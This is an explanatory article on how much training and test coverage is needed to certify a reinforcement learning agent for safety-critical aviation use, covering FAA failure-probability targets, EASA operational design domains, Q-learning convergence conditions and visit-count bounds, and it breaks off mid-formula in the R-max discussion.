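# How much testing coverage is needed before certifying a learned agent for safety-critical use

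## What is being certified, and three meanings of coverage

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It receives rewards or penalties for its actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to rewards. Before such an agent may control an aircraft, or any other machine that can kill people, an authority has to certify it, and the developer has to produce evidence that it will behave acceptably in situations that have not yet arisen. That evidence usually includes a figure for coverage, which is how much of what could happen the agent has already encountered. Engineers use the word "coverage" in at least three senses, and a project can have nearly 100% coverage in one sense and almost none in another.

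### The task the agent learns

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state after each action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there.

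Suppose an agent on board one aircraft has to avoid a second aircraft, the intruder. The numbers here are only illustrative. The state consists of the intruder's height relative to the agent's aircraft, from 1,000 feet below to 1,000 feet above in steps of 100 feet, and the time left until the two aircraft pass, in eight steps of five seconds. That makes 21 × 8 = 168 states. In each state the agent can climb, descend or hold, so there are 504 state-action pairs, each made up of one state and one action available in it. The agent loses 1 point for climbing or descending, because that disturbs the flight, and 1,000 points for a near-collision. Holding carries no penalty.

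A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Here it is simply a table with 168 entries. The value function V(s) gives the total reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards under a given policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a near-collision at the last of the eight decisions weighs 1,000 × 0.95⁷, or about 698 points, at the moment of the first. A companion quantity, Q(s,a), is the expected total if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy after that:

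Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is the transition probability. Suppose the intruder is 200 feet below with five seconds to go, and the chance of a near-collision is 2% if the agent holds, 0.1% if it climbs and 30% if it descends. This is the last decision, so V(s′) is zero. Q is −20 for holding, −2 for climbing and −301 for descending, so the best policy is to climb.

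A real agent does not start out knowing these percentages and has to learn what each action is worth. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA, describes the usual compromise, in which the agent mostly takes the best action it knows but tries a random one with a small probability ε. How often it has tried each pair therefore depends on where its own choices led it.

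The rewards matter as much as the experience. If the penalty for a near-collision were only 10 points, holding would score −0.2 and climbing −1.01, so the agent would learn to hold despite the 2% risk. It would learn to climb only if the penalty were above about 53 points. The learning algorithm would have worked perfectly in both cases. A guarantee that an agent has found the best policy means the best policy for its rewards, so the policy's safety must be shown separately.

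### What a certifying authority accepts

Certification, reduced to its core, is an authority's acceptance of evidence that a defined failure is rare enough. How rare depends on what the failure does. For large aircraft in the United States the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The binding rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires manufacturers to identify the risks in a design systematically and to show that its systems meet the safety requirements. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts numbers on "rare":

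| Class of failure | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

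The last row is the famous one-in-a-billion target. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

Applying the target to the collision-avoidance agent requires knowing how often the aircraft needs the agent. If a threatening encounter happens once in 10,000 flight hours, the agent may fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. In the example, climbing is the optimal action but leaves a 0.1% risk, which would be a hundred times too high if every encounter led to that state. The FAA publishes some of the rates used in this calculation. For example, it accepts a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for gusts and turbulence at the aircraft's design limit. It has no accepted figure for air colder than −70 °C, and an applicant must justify using any probability below 1.

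The allowance also applies to the failure condition as a whole. In its worked example, the FAA adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of faults that lead to the same catastrophe and holds the sum to 10⁻⁹. By the same rule, a learned agent with a thousand bad states, each arising once in 10¹² flight hours, would use up the entire allowance.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour came from rough estimates. In the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that 10% of these came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a collective limit proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹.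 The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it judges that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. It does not present the values as goals for the accident rate.

The FAA treats a calculated result below 10⁻⁹ as some evidence, but not necessarily enough, and will not accept the calculation alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, it also refuses to treat a catastrophe caused by a single failure as sufficiently improbable. A design in which one wrong command from a learned agent can cause the loss of the aircraft is therefore at a disadvantage in certification, however well the agent performs in tests.

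Design errors are a further difficulty, and they matter more for learned agents than for most equipment. The FAA's probability calculations rest on the failure rates of components, which break at a fairly steady rate between their early defects and their wear-out. An agent that descends when it should climb is doing exactly what its policy prescribes, so the fault lies in the design. Engineers traditionally found design errors in simple systems by exhaustive testing. The FAA concedes that this may be impossible for complex systems because nobody can determine all their states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. Its alternative is development assurance, a disciplined process of writing, tracing and checking requirements, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. A learned policy fits this process awkwardly because nobody wrote its 168 entries to satisfy individual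 requirements, and coverage arguments are an attempt to fill that gap.

### Three coverages that can come apart

Training coverage is the share of the state-action space that the agent experienced while learning. In the example, that space has 504 state-action pairs, and the developer can count how often the agent tried each one. Test coverage is the share of a stated set of cases that the developer tried on the finished agent. Someone chooses that set, which might contain 50 encounters or 50,000.

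The operational design domain (ODD) is the declared range of outside-world conditions in which the system is meant to work. Coverage of the ODD is how much of those conditions the evidence from training or tests reaches. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the ODD as a set of operating parameters, the range of each, the distribution of values within that range, and the dependencies between parameters, since the permitted range of one may depend on the value of another. EASA's ODD applies to the learned component and refines a broader operational domain for the whole system. EASA calls a data set complete if it "sufficiently" covers the ODD, but sufficiency is measured against the project's own data quality requirements, so the definition doesn't set a required amount of coverage.

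Suppose a team trains the collision-avoidance agent in a simulator until it has tried all 504 pairs thousands of times, so training coverage is complete. The simulator has only calm air and intruders that fly straight, but the ODD also includes turbulence and intruders that turn and climb. Because turbulence is not part of the agent's state, a climb from 200 feet above the intruder counts as the same pair in smooth and rough air, even though the chances of what happens next differ. The visit counts therefore don't show that training missed a large part of the ODD.

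A second team trains its agent on recorded flights that include every combination of weather, altitude and traffic listed in the ODD. If the pilots always held their altitude, the recordings contain at most 168 of the 504 pairs, or one third. They cover all the listed conditions but contain no information about the effects of climbing or descending.

Test coverage can differ from both. An agent may score 100% by passing all 50 encounters on its test list, even though the intruder starts above it in every one. Conversely, a team that trained its agent broadly across the whole domain may have run only five of its 50 tests. An agent may also act correctly in a state it never met in training, because its policy happens to generalise well. Training coverage is evidence about how the policy was produced, but the authority certifies the behaviour of the finished product. Tests measure that behaviour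 directly, though only for the cases on the list.

Even a large training set gives limited assurance. Alves and colleagues note that superficially similar training sets can lead to very different accuracy, 58% against 92% in one case they cite, and that there are no strong guarantees on when a training set is big enough. They also doubt that any feasible training set will contain the one-in-a-billion circumstances that aviation has to consider. Checking whether a new input lies within the range of past ones does not solve the problem, because the data may be sparse inside that range, and an input well within the limits can still be far from any past input.

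The ODD's weak point is the parameters that nobody thought to include. EASA uses the term "edge case" for a situation that is rare on one parameter and "corner case" for one that is rare on at least two at once. The ODD's listed parameters can describe both. What EASA calls "novelty" is more troublesome, because the situation falls inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside it if the description had included a further parameter. If the ODD for the example lists altitude, speed and weather, a small drone that climbs far faster than any airliner could satisfy every limit and still be unlike anything in the data. Coverage of 100% over the listed parameters would not reveal this gap.

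### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

All of these figures describe a particular policy at a particular time. A developer can freeze the policy, so that the agent stops learning before it enters service. In the example, an inspector could read all 168 entries, and test results from March would still describe the agent in June. The alternative is online learning, where the agent keeps updating itself from what it encounters in operation.

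When an agent learns online, each update leaves the developer with test results for a policy that no longer exists. For this reason, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, conclude that such agents have to be verified while they run. If the policy is a table, an update may affect only a few of the test results, because a single encounter changes only the entries for the states it passed through. With function approximation, where the agent stores what it learned in a formula with adjustable numbers, such as a neural network, an encounter can also change the agent's actions in states it did not pass through. Exploration is a separate danger, because a random action that is harmless in a simulator may cause an accident in the air. EASA limited the second issue of its machine-learning guidance to models frozen at the time of approval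 and postponed reinforcement learning to a later update. Therefore, unless stated otherwise, the agent to be certified is frozen.

A developer might claim that such an agent has learned nearly the best policy for its rewards, that fewer than one encounter in 100,000 ends in a near-collision, that the agent never descends towards an intruder less than 300 feet below it, or that it copes with every condition in its declared domain. Visiting all 504 pairs is relevant mainly to the first claim and hardly at all to the last. Passing 50 tests adds almost no support for the one-in-100,000 claim. Certifiers need to know which of these kinds of coverage, and how much of it, supports each safety claim.

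## Why the convergence theorems require infinitely many visits

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the reinforcement learning algorithm with the best-known convergence guarantee. The agent keeps a table of estimated values for every state-action pair and updates one entry after each action. Under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, every entry converges to its true value. Visit counts are always finite, so a developer can't use them to show that this condition has been met.

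### The update rule

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and finds itself in state s′. It then changes one entry of its table:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × max_b Q(s′,b)]

The Q(s,a) on the right is the old estimate. The expression in square brackets is the target, an estimate of the pair's value based on the latest experience. It is the reward r plus the discount γ times the largest entry for the next state, where b runs over the actions available there. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 90% old estimate and 10% target.

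In the collision-avoidance example, the true values with the intruder 200 feet below and five seconds to go were −20 for holding, −2 for climbing and −301 for descending. Suppose all entries start at 0, and α is 1/2 on a pair's first visit, 1/3 on its second, 1/4 on its third and so on.

- The agent climbs and nothing happens. The reward is −1 and there is no later decision, so the entry for climbing becomes ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5.
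- In another encounter it holds, and a near-collision follows. The entry for holding becomes ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1,000) = −500.
- It holds again and the aircraft pass safely. The entry becomes ⅔ × (−500) + ⅓ × 0, or about −333.

Suppose the agent meets an intruder 200 feet below with ten seconds to go, holds, and arrives in the state just described. The target is 0 + 0.95 × max(−333, −0.5, 0) = 0. The largest entry is the zero for descending, an action the agent has never tried and whose true value is −301. With a correct table, the target would be 0.95 × (−2) = −1.9. The difference is small because the agent can still escape by climbing. If every action in the later state were dangerous, a single untried entry would keep that danger out of the targets for all the states that lead to it.

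### The theorem and its conditions

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the true values of the best policy, written Q*(s,a), if the following hold:

- The task is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- The rewards are bounded, so no single reward can be arbitrarily large.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
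- For each pair, the step sizes used on its successive visits add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

Convergence happens "with probability 1", meaning that the training runs that fail to converge have a total probability of zero. The step sizes in the worked example meet the step-size conditions, since ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit and their squares sum to about 0.64.

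Watkins and Dayan call infinitely many visits the most important condition. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that the condition on step sizes already implies it. The step sizes must add up to infinity, which finitely many steps cannot do because none is larger than 1.

The condition is strong, but Watkins and Dayan add that no other method could guarantee finding the best policy under a weaker one when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose climbing leads to a near-collision 0.1% of the time in one world and 5% of the time in another. An agent that climbs ten times has a 99% chance of seeing no near-collision in the first world and a 60% chance in the second, so if it sees none, no algorithm can tell for certain which world it is in. More climbs make a mistake less likely, but no finite number rules it out.

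The visits don't have to occur in one continuous flight. The theorem still applies if a developer uses a simulator to place the agent directly in a rare state, let it act once, and then move it to another state.

### How the proof works

Watkins and Dayan's own proof uses an imaginary deck of cards. Each card records one step of the agent's experience: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. To find out what an action leads to, a player searches the deck from the newest card down for one with the right state and action, then tosses a biased coin to decide whether to use it or keep searching. If the player accepts no card, they receive the initial value written on the bottom card. The values in the agent's table are exactly the best achievable scores in this card game. As the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real task, but only for state-action pairs that the agent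 keeps trying. With the step sizes used above, if the agent tries a pair nine times and then abandons it, a search for that pair has a one-in-ten chance of ending at the initial value, no matter how many cards are added for other pairs.

*Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) gives a second proof, which shows more clearly what each condition is for. It starts with an idealised learner that knows all the transition probabilities and replaces every entry at once with its expected target. Let D be the largest error anywhere in the table. If every entry in a row is wrong by at most D, their maximum is also wrong by at most D. Averaging over the possible next states cannot increase that error, and the discount then multiplies it by γ, so after one round the largest error is at most γD. Such an operation is called a contraction. With γ = 0.95, an error of 1,000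 falls to at most 950, then 902.5, and is below 1 after 135 rounds. This step requires either γ < 1 or a guarantee that every run eventually ends.

A real learner sees only one outcome at a time, so each of its targets equals the expected target plus noise. The noise is zero on average because the next state depends only on the present state and action, and its spread is finite because rewards are bounded. The condition on the squares then makes the noise average out. If the step size instead stayed at 0.1, the entry for holding would keep fluctuating around −20 with a standard deviation of about 32, so it would often look better than climbing.

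The error in the old entries must also shrink to zero. Each update multiplies the weight of the old value by 1 − α, where α is the step size, and that weight shrinks to zero only if the step sizes add up to infinity. If the step sizes shrink too fast, part of the initial value remains even after infinitely many visits. For example, steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of the initial value in the entry permanently.

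Tsitsiklis combines these pieces in rounds. In each round, he waits until the noise is small, and then until every entry has moved inside a bound slightly larger than γD. The next round starts from that smaller bound. A round cannot end until every pair's entry is inside the bound, so a single pair that stops being visited can keep the proof from going through. The proof also needs a finite table, because with infinitely many pairs there might be no time by which all the entries are inside the bound.

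The value of a state-action pair visited only finitely often can stay wrong for ever, and the agent's own choices can cause this. Suppose the agent's first climb from 200 feet above the intruder ends in a near-collision, a one in 1,000 chance. The entry for climbing drops to ½ × (−1,001) = −500.5. An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry will now almost certainly never climb from that state again. It will settle on holding, whose entry approaches the correct −20, and run a 2% risk of near-collision instead of the 0.1% risk of climbing. More training won't correct the entry for climbing, because the agent no longer climbs from that state.

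Developers usually let an agent choose what to try next based on its experience, but the 1992 proof did not strictly cover this. Tsitsiklis observes that the proof implicitly treats the step sizes as fixed in advance. His version allows the agent's choice to depend on everything it has seen so far, but not on outcomes that have yet to occur.

Convergence proofs are easy to get wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists published results with serious gaps, one of which led to the withdrawal of a main claim in a peer-reviewed paper. Zhang therefore wrote the first proof of Q-learning's convergence that a computer has checked line by line. It covers a finite task in which the agent explores by a fixed rule that keeps reaching every state-action pair, with step sizes from a particular family. It doesn't cover exploration rules that change during learning, which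 Zhang left for later work. A typical training run uses such a rule, so it relies on older proofs that no computer has checked.

### Agents that learn from their own behaviour

Q-learning's target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, regardless of which action the agent takes, so the agent can behave at random and still learn the values of the best policy. On-policy algorithms instead estimate the value of the agent's actual behaviour. The standard example, Sarsa, replaces max_b Q(s′,b) in the update with Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. Sarsa's estimates therefore include any reward lost to random exploration.

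Sarsa needs a second condition besides infinitely many visits. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that Sarsa finds the best policy if the agent also becomes "greedy in the limit", meaning that the share of actions other than the one that looks best shrinks to zero. The agent therefore has to keep exploring forever, but less and less often. One schedule that works is to act at random with probability c/n on the n-th visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. The sum of c/n is infinite, so the agent keeps trying every action, but c/n itself goes to zero.

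Under this schedule, "infinitely often" can mean very few tries in practice. With c = 0.9, the agent makes about 13 random choices in its first million visits to a state. If there are three actions, each one that does not look best gets roughly four tries. Four tries are very unlikely to include a near-collision if the action causes one only once in 1,000 times.

If the agent keeps exploring at a constant rate, Sarsa converges instead to the best policy for an agent that must keep exploring at that rate. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example. Without exploration, the better of two actions has a value of 75.8 and the other 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, the order reverses, with 58.6 for the first and 58.8 for the second, because the first route passes through a state where a random choice lowers the expected reward. If a developer trains an agent this way and then switches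 exploration off to freeze the policy, the learned values describe behaviour that the finished product no longer shows. The resulting policy may be more cautious than the optimal one, which could be an advantage, but the theorem does not establish that it is safe.

Singh and colleagues also assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state. A simulator satisfies this assumption by starting a new encounter after each crash, which a real aircraft cannot do.

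### Uneven visits slow everything down

Two training runs can both satisfy the theorem and differ enormously in speed. Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, considered a learner that draws its state-action pairs independently from a fixed distribution and uses steps of one over the visit count. For discounts above ½ he proved that the error after t updates is eventually at most

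B / t^(R(1 − γ))

where B is a constant that depends on the task and R is the probability of the least frequently drawn pair divided by that of the most frequent. If the learner draws all pairs equally often, R is 1. (When R(1 − γ) is ½ or more, a different bound applies.)

With γ = 0.95 and every pair visited equally often, the exponent is 0.05, so halving the bound takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many updates. If the rarest pair comes up half as often as the most common one, halving the bound takes about a trillion times as many. If it comes up a tenth as often, the factor is 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

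Uneven visits slow learning because the step size for each state-action pair shrinks as the agent visits it. By the time a rare pair has produced useful information, the agent has visited the common pairs so often that their values barely change in response. In collision avoidance, the rare pairs are likely to be the close encounters, where a wrong value does the most harm. A team that trains on ordinary traffic therefore gets the slowest learning where it most needs accuracy, which is a good reason to start many simulated encounters in dangerous states.

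The figures are upper limits on the error, and Szepesvári says they are not tight, so a real run may do far better. Learning is also faster with other step sizes. A developer cannot use the result to decide when to stop, since nobody knows B in advance and the bound holds only "eventually". The result also does not directly cover an agent that becomes greedy in the limit, because the share of visits to inferior actions then falls to zero, and so does R. Szepesvári expected the same rates to hold in that case but did not prove it.

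### From the theorem to a certificate

Even infinitely many visits would yield only the best policy for the agent's rewards, and the rewards may leave out a hazard. In the mirror image of the earlier state, with the intruder 200 feet above, descending is worth −2 and holding −20. If the agent is flying close to the ground and 5% of descents from this state end in a crash, but the designers set no penalty for hitting the ground, more visits will only bring the entry for descending closer to −2. With a 1,000-point penalty for hitting the ground, descending would be worth −52 and the agent would hold.

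Researchers have published rewards with flaws this serious. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could compare the total reward of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives normally and then crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

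The team also worked out how often a car could crash under each reward function before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, a crash loses 90 and staying parked earns nothing. Driving is then the better choice as long as more than nine trips in ten succeed, which for 10-kilometre trips means about one crash every 95 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving was better than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply, and all were research prototypes rather than products submitted for approval. But an agent that converged perfectly on any of the other eight would still be unfit for the road.

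Such lenient penalties have a practical purpose, because an agent that drives badly at the start of training may learn from a large crash penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A certifier would then have to check the final reward function before looking at any visit counts.

Convergence is not necessary for safety either. Suppose that moving away from the intruder never raises the risk, and consider a policy that always climbs if the intruder is level or below and descends if it is above. No policy in the example is safer with respect to the intruder. This one is still suboptimal, because it loses 1 point for a manoeuvre even when the intruder is 1,000 feet away and holding would do, which adds up to at most 6.7 discounted points over eight decisions. An engineer could write this policy in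 one line without any training, so all its visit counts would be zero. A learned table can also contain badly wrong values and still produce safe behaviour, because the policy depends only on which entry in each row is the largest. On the related question of performance, Singh and colleagues mention that several of the field's early successes, including the best backgammon program of its time, came from agents that always took the best-looking action, without the exploration that the theorems require.

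The last difficulty is that certification applies to a policy frozen after a finite amount of training. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that convergence of the table makes the greedy policy optimal only in the limit of endless training. In the 200-foot state, the true value of climbing is 18 points higher than that of holding, so the table is certain to rank them correctly once both errors are below 9. The theorem guarantees that the errors will eventually fall that low, but the developer cannot tell when they have, because measuring them would require the true values.

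Suppose the team stops after trying each of the 504 pairs 50 times, for a total of 25,200 trials. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 holds in the 200-foot state ended in a near-collision. In that case, the table shows 0 for holding and, if the 50 climbs also passed without incident, about −1 for climbing. The frozen policy will then hold, with a 2% risk of a near-collision each time, although the safety target allowed only one failure in 100,000 encounters. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which doesn't limit the error after any finite number of visits.

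## Finite visit counts: rules of thumb and proved bounds

Developers have to stop training at some point, and would like to know how many visits to each state-action pair make the learned values accurate enough to use. The visit count N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. Engineering guidance on learned agents gives no threshold for it. Developers can calculate one statistically, but it depends on the error they will tolerate, and at the accuracy required in aviation it can reach billions of visits per pair.

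### What engineers check instead

van Wesel and Goodloe work through an automatic gearbox that learns by Q-learning when to shift up, shift down or stay in gear. Its state consists of the car's speed, the engine speed in steps of 500 revolutions per minute (RPM) and the current gear. They never say how many visits would be enough. They list convergence among their assumptions, because Q-learning has a convergence proof, and also make it a requirement, along with a limit on how slowly the agent may converge. Both requirements are left to mathematical proof before operation, although they accept that such guarantees may not hold up in practice. They also see no straightforward way to measure convergence. A developer can track the total reward over recent runs, but a dip may only mean that the environment has changed.

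Most of their checks concern the agent's behaviour. If the policy is frozen and always picks the same action in a given state, a developer can extract it and check rules such as "never shift down in first gear". This check needs no visits. Rules about consequences, such as "the chance of pushing the engine above 6,000 RPM must be at most 10⁻⁵", are harder to check because they require a model of how the car responds. If nobody has such a model, the developer can estimate one during training, but the accuracy of each estimated probability then depends on the number of visits behind it.

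The gearbox keeps learning on the road, so van Wesel and Goodloe run most checks during operation. A monitor inspects the table entries that each update changes, blocks forbidden actions and watches for forbidden sequences, such as shifting up and immediately down again. It also checks that the car is within its assumed conditions, including slopes of no more than 20%. For agents in general, they suggest raising a warning when an input did not occur in the training data. This amounts to a visit threshold of one, since a pair that the agent had tried once would pass. They consider this warning a poor fit for agents that keep learning, whose training data has no clear end.

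### A monitor for learning quality

*Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) estimates how uncertain an agent's learned values still are. Its monitor runs beside the agent and does not change how the agent learns. The monitor needs the list of states and actions, the current policy, and a record of every transition (state, action, reward, next state). From this record, it estimates the transition probabilities and rewards, then uses them to estimate the policy's value in each state, V̂(s).

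The monitor then estimates two kinds of error in V̂. The bias is the average amount by which V̂ would miss the true value if the team collected the data many times over. It arises because V̂ involves products of estimated probabilities, and the average of a product of noisy numbers is generally not the product of their averages. The variance measures how much V̂ would scatter between those repetitions. The approximate formulas are

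bias(V̂) ≈ γ²XQV̂ + γXB

cov(V̂) ≈ XWXᵀ

where the monitor computes the matrices X, Q, B and W from the recorded transitions and the estimated model. The diagonal of cov(V̂) holds the variance for each state, and its square root is the standard deviation. The full formulas contain a further term that shrinks as the least-visited pair gains visits. The monitor ignores this term.

The formulas work only if the agent has visited every pair at least once, so the monitor reports "unverified" until then. After that, it divides the bias and the standard deviation by V̂(s) and compares the results with limits set by the developer. For example, Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho require a bias below 5% and a standard deviation below 2% in every state. The monitor reports "violated" until every state meets both limits, and then "satisfied".

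The test case is a fictional police department that sends a patrol car to one of three areas in each of six hourly shifts. This gives 18 states and 54 state-action pairs, with rewards from 0 to 3 for the severity of the crime the patrol spots. In simulation, the bias and standard deviation both shrank towards zero as the record grew. When the monitor first returned "satisfied", the true error was smaller than the estimated bias.

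The monitor can also estimate how far the policy is from the best one. It uses 5% of the record to find a good policy and the other 95% to evaluate it, since a policy tends to look too good on the data that produced it. Another function predicts how many transitions a re-evaluation will need. For a fixed patrol schedule with changed rewards, it predicted 62, and about 30 were enough. So few suffice because the monitor already had the transition probabilities and the method assumes that rewards are not random.

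For a safety case, the one-visit requirement is much too weak, and the percentages can be misleading. In the 200-foot state of the collision-avoidance example, climbing has a value of −2 and carries a 0.1% risk of a near-collision. The reward from a single climb has a standard deviation of about 32, so it takes about 624,000 climbs to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 2% of the value. But the monitor has to estimate the standard deviation from the climbs so far, and there is a 95% chance that the first 50 all pass safely, each with a reward of −1. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the monitor would accept −1 as the settled value.

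### A count from Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality avoids this trap because it doesn't use the observed spread. Suppose each visit to a pair gives an independent outcome between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a near-collision and 0 otherwise. After n visits, the chance that the observed average is off by ε or more is at most

2 × e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the tolerated error, not the exploration rate. To keep this chance at or below δ, the agent needs

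n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

visits. With an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and n is ln(40)/0.02 = 184.4, so one pair needs 185 visits.

A developer usually wants all the estimates to be right at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of 1,000 estimates is off is no more than the sum of their individual chances, so it is enough to allow each pair a δ of 0.05/1,000. Then n is ln(40,000)/0.02 = 529.8, so each pair needs 530 visits, or 530,000 in total. *RECREG* (2026), a method that lets a learning agent take an action only if a backup policy could still keep it safe afterwards, also counts the visits to each pair and applies a union bound over all of them.

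Going from one pair to 1,000 does not even triple the visits per pair, but cutting the error to a tenth multiplies them by 100. The 504 pairs of the collision-avoidance example show what that means for different claims, each with 95% confidence for all pairs at once:

| Claim about the 200-foot state | Tolerated error | Visits per pair | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending (30% risk) is more dangerous than holding (2%) | 0.1 | 496 | 250,000 |
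| Holding (2%) is more dangerous than climbing (0.1%) | 0.0095 | about 55,000 | 28 million |
| The risk of each action is known to within one in 100,000 | 0.00001 | about 50 billion | 25 trillion |

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of outcomes, so it requires more visits than necessary when events are rare. Sharper inequalities would require far fewer visits in the last two rows. Counting failure-free test runs is another way to support a claim about a low failure rate with fewer visits.

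However, an agent can meet these visit counts without ever seeing a rare disaster. Suppose one action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to disaster. After 530 visits, the chance that the agent has never seen the disaster is 0.9999⁵³⁰, or about 0.95. Its estimate would then be zero, which is well within the guaranteed error of 0.1, so the guarantee holds even though the agent has not detected the danger. If each of 1,000 pairs had such a transition, the agent would miss about 950 of them. It would need about 30,000 visits to a given pair for a 95% chance of seeing the disaster even once, and 1 in 10,000 is still ten times the failure rate that the example's safety target allows.

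### The cost of reaching every pair

A requirement of 530 visits everywhere can be hard to meet because the agent has to reach each state first. For example, a combination lock with 30 positions and two buttons has only 60 state-action pairs. At each position, one button moves the lock to the next position and the other sends it back to the start.

An agent that presses buttons at random opens the lock with probability 1/2³⁰ per attempt, so it needs about 1.07 billion attempts on average. After a billion attempts, there is still a 39% chance that it has never succeeded. The training log would look impressive after only a million attempts, with about 500,000 visits to each button at the first position, but there is a 94% chance that the agent would never have reached position 25. Giving each button at the last position 530 visits would take about 570 billion attempts.

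An agent that remembers which buttons failed does far better, because each failed attempt rules out one wrong button. It opens the lock within 31 attempts and needs 31 × 530 = 16,430 attempts to press every button 530 times. A team with a simulator can start the lock at any position and needs only 60 × 530 = 31,800 single presses. The size of a training run is therefore weak evidence of coverage unless the developer also reports the lowest visit count and how the agent explored.

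*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves a limit on directed exploration by an agent that always moves toward the state it is least certain about. If N measurements make a state certain enough, and no two of the S states are more than D steps apart, exploration ends within D × S × N transitions. With 1,000 states, 530 measurements per state and a maximum distance of 20 steps, that is 10.6 million transitions.

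### Known states

In 2002, Kearns and Singh published E³ (for "explicit explore or exploit"), an algorithm that uses a visit threshold during learning. In a state it does not know well, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action there enough times, the state counts as "known". The agent then builds a partial model of the task from the known states and treats all other states as a single unexplored state.

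The agent uses this model to compute two plans, one that earns as much reward as possible within the known states and one that is as likely as possible to leave them. Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of the two is always worthwhile. If the best policy earns its reward in the known states, the agent can find a plan that does about as well. Otherwise, the best policy must have a reasonable chance of leaving those states, so the agent can find a plan that does too. Each successful exploration adds a visit to an unknown state, so exploration must eventually end.

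Their threshold for a known state is of the order of

(S × T × G / ε)⁴ × Var × ln(1/δ)

tries of each action. S is the number of states, T the number of steps that the agent plans ahead, G the largest total reward over those steps and Var the largest variance of the rewards. Doubling the number of states or halving the error ε makes the threshold 16 times as high.

The proof sets rare transitions aside. If each has a probability of at most β, the chance of meeting any of them within T steps is at most β × S × T, so for a small enough β they hardly change the expected total reward. Ignoring them is reasonable for an agent whose only goal is reward, but the rare transitions may be the ones that kill people. On the collision-avoidance agent's scale, where a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points, an error of 1 point in expected reward is enough to miss a near-collision risk of one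 in 1,000, which is 100 times the one in 100,000 that the safety target allowed.

*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)* (2021) extends the idea to agents that must keep a separate safety cost within limits. Its threshold has the same form and the same fourth-power growth, but G is now the larger of the greatest total reward and the greatest total cost. Tracking cost separately keeps hazards from being hidden in the reward, but the guarantee still concerns expected cost.

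Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-max* (2002) is a simpler method that needs only one plan. The agent initially assumes that every untested action leads to a place that gives the maximum reward forever, so it seeks out actions it does not yet know. It drops this assumption for each action once it has tried that action often enough. Over any T steps, the agent either gets close to the best possible reward or has a guaranteed minimum chance of trying something unknown. Strehl, Li and Littman later analysed both E³ and R-max in a single framework.

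R-max states its threshold with the constants included. An action in a given state becomes known after

(4 × S × T × R / ε)³

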